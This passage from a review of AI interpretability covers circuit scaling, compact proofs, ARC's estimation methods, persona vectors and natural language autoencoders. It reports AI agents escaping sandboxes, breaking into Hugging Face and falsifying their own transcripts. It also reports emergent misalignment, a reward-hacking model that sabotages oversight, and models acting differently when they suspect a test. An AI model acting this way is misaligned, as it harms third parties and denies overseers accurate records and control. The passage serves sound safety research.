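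A mechanism can also remain in larger models but become less important. In the larger models Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads still completed repeated patterns, but learning from examples depended far more on function-vector heads. Checking only that the induction heads were present would have been misleading. Their declining importance shows up when they are removed, which does less and less damage as models grow.

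Finally, a job done by one component in a small model can be spread over many in a larger one. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits tended to have more components in larger models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Removing one component then does little damage, so it can look unimportant even though it still does part of the job.

Suppose one head in a small model produces the right answer's entire lead of 4 logits, but removing the equivalent head in a larger model only reduces the lead from 4 to 3.6. The remaining 3.6 might come from nine other heads of the same type, each contributing 0.4, or from a different mechanism. Removing all the heads of that type should distinguish these cases, because the lead would disappear in the first and fall only to 3.6 in the second. In practice, backup heads can make the result less clear by compensating for the ones removed.

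If the same mechanism is now spread across more heads, someone who wants to monitor or disable the behaviour has to cover more heads of a type they already understand. They need a new explanation if a different mechanism now produces the behaviour.

Researchers can look for these signs by repeating the same measurements at several model sizes, but this works only if the change is gradual or they have enough sizes to compare. In Venkatesh's data, the critical layer for factual recall moved between the models with half a billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and there was no model in between to show a trend.

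### From these models to frontier systems

Trott's largest model has 410 million parameters, and the largest in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits has 2.8 billion. The largest models in the other comparisons have 7 to 9 billion. Shao and colleagues note that direct work on circuits rarely goes beyond about 8 billion parameters. They mention an exception, a 2023 study by Lieberum and others of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion. Venkatesh says the standard methods still worked in that study, but the researchers only partly understood what the components represented.

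Companies generally don't publish the sizes of their most capable systems, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The largest of Trott's four model sizes is about 29 times the smallest, and GPT-3 is about 430 times the largest. A trend across those four sizes is a reason to look for the same trend in larger models, but using it to predict a number for a frontier system would be extreme extrapolation.

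The difference in tasks may matter even more than the difference in size. These studies mostly examine one-token answers on tasks that small models can already do. Many dangerous abilities, such as planning a long cyberattack, are beyond small models, so researchers can't study the mechanisms behind them there. Frontier systems also receive extensive further training after they learn to predict text, but Prakash and others, cited by Shao and colleagues, found that such training often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

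Studying small models is more useful for refuting universal laws than for establishing them. If even one model does a task without a certain circuit, then not all models need it, however frontier systems work. But a law might still hold for large models alone. Trott found that previous-token heads developed on more similar schedules in larger models, and discusses the hypothesis that models converge on similar representations as they grow and see more data. The models studied so far are too small to settle this.

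A mechanism found in small models is therefore a hypothesis about what to look for in a frontier system, and developers have to measure its error on that system. They may be able to start measuring early in training. In the Pythia models, previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion of 300 billion training tokens. Developers would have to repeat the measurements as training continued, because a head that does the expected job early on may have stopped doing it by the end.

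## Can a known mechanism be turned into a guarantee about behaviour?

Unlike a prediction, which can succeed a thousand times and fail on the next input, a proof holds for every input it covers. Proofs about a trained network are possible in principle because the network is a fixed piece of arithmetic. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers, but a language model has far too many inputs for this. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing the mechanism could replace most of the checking.

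They prove statements such as "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any network of a given design, and the calculation is a run of that program on one network's weights. A good proof is short and tight. Its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness is

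$$\frac{b}{\bar{s}}$$

where $b$ is the proven accuracy and $\bar{s}$ the true accuracy. Running every input gives a perfect tightness of 1 but an extremely long proof. A program that always outputs 0% is very short and never wrong, but useless.

The general argument holds for any weights, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. None of the tests that interpretability illusions pass offers this protection.

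### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are $64^4$ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% of them right.

The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others worked in the same way. From the last position, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Four facts about the weights support this account:

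- Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. Each increase of 1 multiplies it by about 3.4, so a number that beats the other three by at least 3 gets about 93% of the attention or more.
- The order of the numbers hardly matters.
- Copying a number raises its own logit more than any other, at least for numbers above about 6. Only about one input in 7,000 contains nothing larger.
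- The last number also affects the output directly, without passing through the head, but this effect is small.

The first shortcut needs little of this. Take the input 50, 20, 30, 10. The head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, so if we ignore order and multiply by the total weight, each number makes a separate contribution for or against any given wrong answer. Let $A$ be the combined contribution of the 50 and the final 10, and let $g(20)$ and $g(30)$ be those of the other two, with positive values favouring the wrong answer. Suppose the network is right on 50, 20, 20, 10 and on 50, 30, 30, 10. Then

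$$A + 2g(20) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad A + 2g(30) < 0$$

Adding these and halving the result gives $A + g(20) + g(30) < 0$, so we know without running the network that it must also be right on the original input.

The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$ = 262,144 such combinations, and for each one the program allows for different numbers of copies and assumes the least favourable order.

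Shorter proofs rely more on the mechanism. Since small numbers get little attention, the program can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them, instead of checking each one. The table shows the average results for some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
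| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also group the numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect, with a crude error limit | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The advantage grows with the number of possible inputs. For networks that return the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second proof's method took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%. Random sampling puts the true figure at about 99.5% but can't guarantee it. The proof covers all $64^{20}$ possible inputs, so it applies to any new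 input without a separate argument.

### How small errors weaken a bound

The bounds get weaker because a proof must assume that the parts the explanation omits take whatever values do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

Suppose that the right answer leads by 4.5 logits and that ten unexplained components each shift the lead by 0.5, up or down. If their directions are unrelated, the lead disappears only when all ten lower it, which happens on about one input in 1,000. But if nobody can show that the directions are unrelated, a proof has to allow for all ten lowering the lead on every input, so it cannot guarantee the right answer on any input.

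Errors can grow even faster when a network multiplies components together. The attention scores in these transformers come from a product of several weight matrices. The resulting table of scores is very simple, with one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the final bound trivial. Multiplying the matrices out would have fixed this, but the proof was meant to avoid that kind of computation.

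They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will be worse in language models, which have many more layers and much larger unexplained remainders.

### Testing two explanations by proof

A proof can also show how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Researchers have used compact proofs to examine two competing accounts of how networks learn group operations.

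A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, because doing one rearrangement after another gives another rearrangement, and so do the hours on a clock face under addition. The networks have a single hidden layer, take two elements as input and must output the result of combining them.

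*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and convert the product back into an element. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the experiment and concluded instead that each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and responds the same way to every member of a class.

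Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that neither account had included. In their main example, the matrices move five evenly spaced points on a four-dimensional sphere, just as the rearrangements move five objects. Each neuron measures the position of one of these points along a fixed direction. This measurement depends on the matrix, as the first account implies, and is the same for all rearrangements that send the point to the same place, as the second implies.

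The new account also explained why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first family moves a set of five points, which takes at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the second needs at least ten points and therefore at least 10² = 100 neurons.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues had a program build an idealised network that follows it exactly. Because of the symmetry, this network's right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of elements, so a single run finds it. For each pair, the program then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right on that pair. Weapons scientists make the same comparison when they check that a margin exceeds its uncertainty.

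The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on the rearrangements of five objects, but it could prove nothing for about half of the 100. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running a network on every pair. A program based on the coset account proved nothing for any of the networks.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their explanation, for instance because the neurons measured along different directions. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so those properties alone could not have shown which networks fit the explanation.

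A bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since whoever translates the explanation into a proof may write one that is looser than the explanation allows. But a high bound is strong evidence that the explanation captures enough of the network to account for its answers, even if other explanations might too. Interventions on activations were less informative here. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset paper's experiments on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction as the original ones.

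### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' work but doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is very hard to prove that things are unrelated. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though there is no reason to expect any other proportion.

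ARC therefore works on heuristic explanations, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection that changes the estimate. In the example with ten unexplained components, a heuristic estimate would be one failure in about 1,000 inputs. For the networks that return the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

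A heuristic explanation could be made to fit anything if it had enough adjustable parts, like a weapons code with too many knobs. ARC's answer is to count the cost of these parts in bits. It adds the surprise of the explanation, meaning everything in it that just happened to work out, to whatever surprise remains once the explanation is known. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight inputs. If each output could equally well have been "false", the surprise is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. This costs 1 bit and reduces the total to

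$$1 + 256 \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 107$$

A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Checking this gate by gate takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

Since 2025, ARC has had the more practical goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this might be possible. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is $10^{-18}$, so it would take around $10^{18}$ random inputs to observe a catastrophe. Estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million inputs.

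This saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out that possibility, while a heuristic estimate stands only until someone finds the connection. ARC hopes to find such connections reliably by searching thoroughly for structure, but a confident estimate after a poor search could be worse than no estimate.

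### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, describes a method that starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the approximate means, variances and correlations of the activations, and more complicated statistics of the same kind, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), the method was more accurate than sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation, although it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

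*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind these results, proves only that the error is small on average over random weights as the layers become infinitely wide. It does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any particular network. The method also breaks down as networks get deeper. In June 2026, ARC announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on it for networks with eight hidden layers.

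Trained networks are much harder, because training creates connections between activations that the method would ignore. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten weights and takes a list of two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. When the numbers are close, it compares $a_0x_0$ with $a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on the weights. Since $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about 1 part in 2,000, the network makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost equal, or on about one random input in 13,000. Calculating this error rate takes a few steps, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it.

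The largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC also made a serious attempt to understand a network with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Five of its 16 neurons keep track of various running maximums, but most of the others were too densely connected to interpret. ARC said that matching the accuracy of random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

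ARC now hopes to record structure as training creates it, instead of looking for it in the finished weights. In a personal overview from 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote that the organisation didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that there is no obvious reason for an explanation of a network's good performance to include scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, if the scheming makes no difference to performance. In a 2026 comment on the post, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the answers to most such questions had become much clearer.

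### Estimating rare outputs

These methods would be most valuable for behaviour too rare to show up in tests. In ARC's random networks, the new method sometimes estimated an output's probability to within 30% when random sampling with about the same amount of computation would have had only a 1% chance of producing that output even once.

The results for language models are less encouraging. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), an earlier ARC paper, compared two approaches on small transformers. The first uses the distribution of a model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often the model would produce a given token. The second, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and corrects for having favoured them. On average over eight kinds of text, the best activation-based method had an error score of 3.8 on one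 model and 4.9 on another, while the two versions of importance sampling scored between 2.2 and 3.3. Always guessing the same probability scored between 6 and 7. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from 2025, ARC still reported that methods using a model's internals did better than random sampling but worse than the best methods that don't use them.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. The activation-based method wrongly treats uncorrelated quantities as independent and tends to overestimate. An overestimate can waste an auditor's time, but an estimate of zero could lead a developer to believe that a dangerous behaviour never occurs.

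The paper's own method divides a rare event into less rare steps. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for nine levels, the probability of reaching the ninth level is $10^{-9}$, but each step only requires measuring a one-in-ten event.

### Writing down the property

The networks in these studies are far smaller than the language models in which researchers trace circuits. The transformers in Gross and colleagues' proofs have roughly 8,300 to 12,600 weights, calculated from their stated dimensions.

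Even if the methods worked on much larger models, a guarantee would cover only the inputs and the property written into it. Gross and colleagues' approach works for any property with a formal specification, such as "return the largest number", but harmful conduct doesn't have one. A researcher could formalise a claim about the logit of a refusal's first word, but a model could satisfy it by refusing at first and then give dangerous instructions. If a model controls a power grid, whether a command is harmful also depends on the state of the grid, so a specification would have to describe the grid as well as the model.

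One way around this is to define harm as whatever a detector flags. ARC suggests building the detector from other AI models that investigate each output, then estimating how often it would flag one. This gives researchers a precisely defined quantity to estimate, but a low estimate shows only that the detector would rarely flag an output. ARC acknowledges that a model more capable than its detector might learn to fool it. The 2026 overview calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

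The inputs are just as hard to specify. Gross and colleagues made every sequence of numbers equally likely, and ARC's random networks receive inputs drawn from a bell curve. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. The overview proposes learning it from samples, on the grounds that the outside world, unlike a model's weights, has not been optimised to look good to us. This may work for everyday requests, but there are no samples from a situation that has never occurred. Someone would have to decide which inputs such a situation might produce, and the guarantee would not cover any they left out.

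## Can internal findings predict the conduct of a whole AI agent?

Even a perfect prediction of one output covers very little of what an AI agent does. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps. It writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. After a few hundred steps, most of what the agent reads results from its earlier actions. In the studies of single tasks, researchers chose the input, but they can't know an agent's input at step 1,000 without knowing what it did in the previous 999.

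*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations, and METR couldn't query the model afterwards. Henry thinks the activations went unexamined partly because the tools are immature, and quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought.

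### Does someone have to run the agent to find out?

Some sceptics argue that better tools wouldn't help much, because agents are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn the outcome of the process faster than by carrying out every step. Certain cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple rules, appear to be irreducible, and changing a single cell at the start can change the whole pattern later. The sceptics expect an advanced agent to resemble an ecosystem, whose future depends on its surroundings as much as on its parts. They conclude that the most efficient way to predict what an agent will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and that knowing its internals provides no shortcut.

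They are surely right about detailed forecasts. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of an agent's steps, and that after one wrong prediction the forecast and the agent go separate ways. The chance of forecasting a whole run of 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

and for 5,000 steps it is only 0.7%.

People rarely need a forecast of every step. Someone who knows that a chess program searches many moves ahead and prefers positions that lead to a win can predict that it will beat an amateur, even if they can't predict its moves. Chemists successfully predict reactions under new conditions with models that leave out most of the detail, and weapons scientists work without tracking individual atoms. Ecologists have had much less success with coarse models, so predictability is a matter of degree. We can't work out which coarse facts about a system are predictable just by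 calling it "irreducible".

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and argues that the study of AI should likewise focus on higher-level properties. This argument opposes explaining networks part by part, but it assumes that AI behaviour can be forecast at some level of description.

The sceptics have a better argument, which is that coarse laws may come from watching behaviour. Biologists know that evolution gave animals a drive for sex, which usually leads to offspring, rather than a drive to maximise offspring. They learned this mostly from behaviour, including what people do when contraception is available, and hardly at all from reading genomes. If the useful laws of AI conduct can be learned the same way, developers could find them without studying a model's internals.

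The chess example is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 60% chance of moving it towards its goal and a 40% chance of moving it away, independently of the other steps. Nobody could predict the exact sequence of 1,000 steps, but we could predict that most of them will be towards the goal and be wrong only about once in ten billion runs. Now suppose each step also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an irreversible, harmful act. The chance of at least one such act is about 1% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 100,000. So as a run gets longer, we can be more confident that a capable agent will reach its goal, but less confident that it will do no damage on the way.

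An agent's steps aren't independent either, because one odd action can change everything it reads afterwards. This is a problem for ARC, which hopes to estimate a model's rate of catastrophic failure and train the model to lower that estimate. The estimate requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, and an agent's own actions produce many of those inputs.

### Character as a summary variable

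People forecast each other's behaviour from traits such as honesty and caution, so a model's character is an obvious candidate for a coarse law. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers can find one automatically from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. They collect activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

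$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor the trait while the model runs by measuring how far an activation extends along $v$.

The Anthropic researchers also used the vectors to predict how fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, would shift the model's character. They did this by measuring how strongly the training data expressed a trait inside the model. A developer could use such predictions to reject a dataset that would make the model more flattering or more malicious before spending money on training.

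However, someone has to think of a trait before they can measure it, so the method will not detect a change in character that nobody has named. A trait's average level also doesn't predict how an agent will act in a particular situation. Like a person, an agent could be honest on the whole and still lie in one situation that matters.

The vectors seem to last through training better than individual attention heads, some of which change function. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits at successive stages of the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and used them to steer the finished assistant. Even the early vectors worked. The later stages that turn the model into an assistant mostly changed how strongly it expressed the traits. The largest reduction came when the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the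 other. If this holds for other models, a developer could start to measure character long before a model is finished.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-documented case of a character change is what Betley and others called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and were surprised to find that it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

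The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause in three stages:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They gave the original and the fine-tuned models 44 test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and selected 1,000 features from those whose average activation had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models made them behave better.

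The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several of the other features relate to sarcasm.

They suggest that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. Training on bad car advice strengthens those characters, because this makes the bad advice more probable, and the rest of their behaviour comes along with it. A rough analogy is a reader trying to guess who wrote an advice column. Suppose the author is helpful with a probability of 99% and malicious with a probability of 1%, and that a helpful author gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one piece of dangerous advice, the probability that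 the author is malicious is already 34%, and after two it is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5^2}{0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.01^2} \approx 96\%$$

The reader would then expect bad advice on every subject.

The toxic persona feature's rise after fine-tuning perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across all the subjects tested, and similar features could separate them using a single prompt. But the researchers had selected the feature using misaligned models from the same experiments, so the test partly reused the data that produced the explanation.

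Two other results are closer to predictions. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose substantially at 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model they trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions but turned out to be more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

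An alarm at 5% is ambiguous. The model may already misbehave, but too rarely for 44 questions to reveal it, or it may be harmless but closer to the point where it would start to misbehave. An assessor who rejected every such model would be safe but might reject many good ones. To derive a law from the alarm, researchers would have to measure how often a given rise in the feature's activation precedes a given amount of misconduct, in models they had not used to choose the feature.

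A single number would not describe a model's character well. Amplifying the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, though amplifying other features could cause those. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in quite the pattern that amplifying any one feature produced. Wang and colleagues also call their case relatively easy, since they already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it on demand, and compared models before and after a brief period of training. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic features were still in the top 100. Someone who didn't already know about the misbehaviour would have had to pick these four out of the list. These results also cover only answers to questions, whereas an agent can carry out illegal acts itself.

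Later work has made the account more plausible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that fine-tuning amplified the same categories of feature in every model tested, including manipulation, sarcasm and role-play, and suppressed others, such as refusal and empathetic language. But most of the features that changed strongly had no apparent connection to alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, then tested their effects against random controls. The directions had to be extracted first because those taken from a misaligned model might only reflect the effects of fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap similarly report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

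### If a model suspects a test

It might still be simpler to give an agent thousands of realistic tasks and count how often it misbehaves. But this works only if its behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $a$ when it suspects a test and at a rate $b$ when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on a fraction $s$ of occasions, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

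$$sa + (1 - s)b$$

Let $a$ be zero and $b$ be 2%. If the model is suspicious in 90% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, it misbehaves in 0.2% of tests and 1.9% of real tasks. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.2% more precisely.

Good conduct in a test could also mean either that the model is well behaved or that it behaves well only when it believes someone is watching. This ambiguity is one answer to sceptics who want to derive coarse laws from behaviour alone. If researchers could measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested, they could estimate $b$ using only the tests in which it had none. They would still have to check that these tests didn't differ from the others in some other way, such as being easier.

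Beliefs about scoring seem to have affected how agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Henry reports METR's finding that the agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them, though no such scorer existed. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

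Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, but researchers can't rely on them to do so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unstated suspicion of being tested is therefore likely to become a bigger problem.

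### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that can pick up such suspicion. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One receives a single activation $h$ from the model under study and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt version, $\hat{h}$, as close as possible to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

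$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A paragraph can score well without being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the score kept rising as the paragraphs degenerated into garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be thinking about at a given point in a text. To test for hidden codes, they also paraphrased the paragraphs, shuffled their order or translated them into French. These changes reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the paragraphs' ordinary meaning.

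In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a software tool, a basic step in an agent's work. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account. Words about deception appeared only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive.

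The researchers can also edit the text, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit" in a couplet, they changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse. Claude then wrote about a mouse or a house, but this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The text evidently captures some of what affects the output, but far from all of it.

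The autoencoder's output also contains plenty of false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text Claude was reading, because they had no comparable way to check claims about what Claude was thinking.

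### Checking the readings of suspicion

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and in the example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the autoencoder's description of Claude's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

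Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude believed this, the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief and checked whether the readings changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the response as suspicious if the text for any of them referred to a test. An automated grader judged this, and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

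They first compared tests with real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate of suspicion was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never expressed suspicion in words. The comparison is fairly rough, because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

Next, the researchers added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they used, adding it produced more readings of suspicion and subtracting it produced fewer. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Suspicion fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

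Together, these results are good evidence that the readings rise and fall with something like suspicion, but the readings aren't a calibrated measurement. A rate of 20% isn't Claude's estimate of the chance that it is being tested, and checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would produce a higher rate. On the blackmail test, suspicion appeared less often in the readings than in what Claude wrote. Sampling may explain part of this gap. If suspicion is visible at only 20 tokens in a response of 5,000, a sample of 50 has an 18% chance of including one of them. But sampling can't explain the whole gap, because even tokens right next to the written suspicion often had no sign of it.

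These checks test whether the readings track suspicion, not whether the suspicion changed what Claude did. The nearest evidence for that comes from a toy experiment in which Claude was asked for an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and altered one activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. So a belief about grading that Claude didn't express can determine its answer. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the publicly available version of Claude.

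Agents also generate too much text to read in full this way. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An agent that took 2,000 steps of 500 tokens each would produce a million tokens, and the autoencoder would have to write 500 million to cover them all. Auditors would have to choose which parts of the transcript to examine, which is difficult if they don't yet know what went wrong.

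### Predicting thoughts in advance

In October 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that highly capable AI is likely to be catastrophic, proposed a stricter standard. He thinks someone who understands an AI should be able to predict its thoughts, even where they differ from human ones.

The condition about non-human thoughts matters because language models learn from human writing. Suppose a model reacts as a person would in 95 situations out of 100. Someone who knows nothing about its internals can predict those 95 reactions by imagining a person. An interpretability researcher who also gets 95 right has not necessarily added anything, and only the other five situations would show whether they had. Imagining a person is therefore the baseline for this standard, much as training settings were the baseline for forecasts of which rule a small model had learned.

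Interpretability researchers have rarely predicted a model's behaviour before anyone observed it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that they mostly explain phenomena someone else has already discovered, and asks for counterexamples. One is the prediction that "@@" would disrupt Claude's line breaks, a mistake very unlike a human's, though the researchers had first seen the attention heads respond to "@@" in code. The toxic persona feature gave warning of misalignment before tests detected it, but OpenAI's researchers found the feature only because emergent misalignment had already surprised the field.

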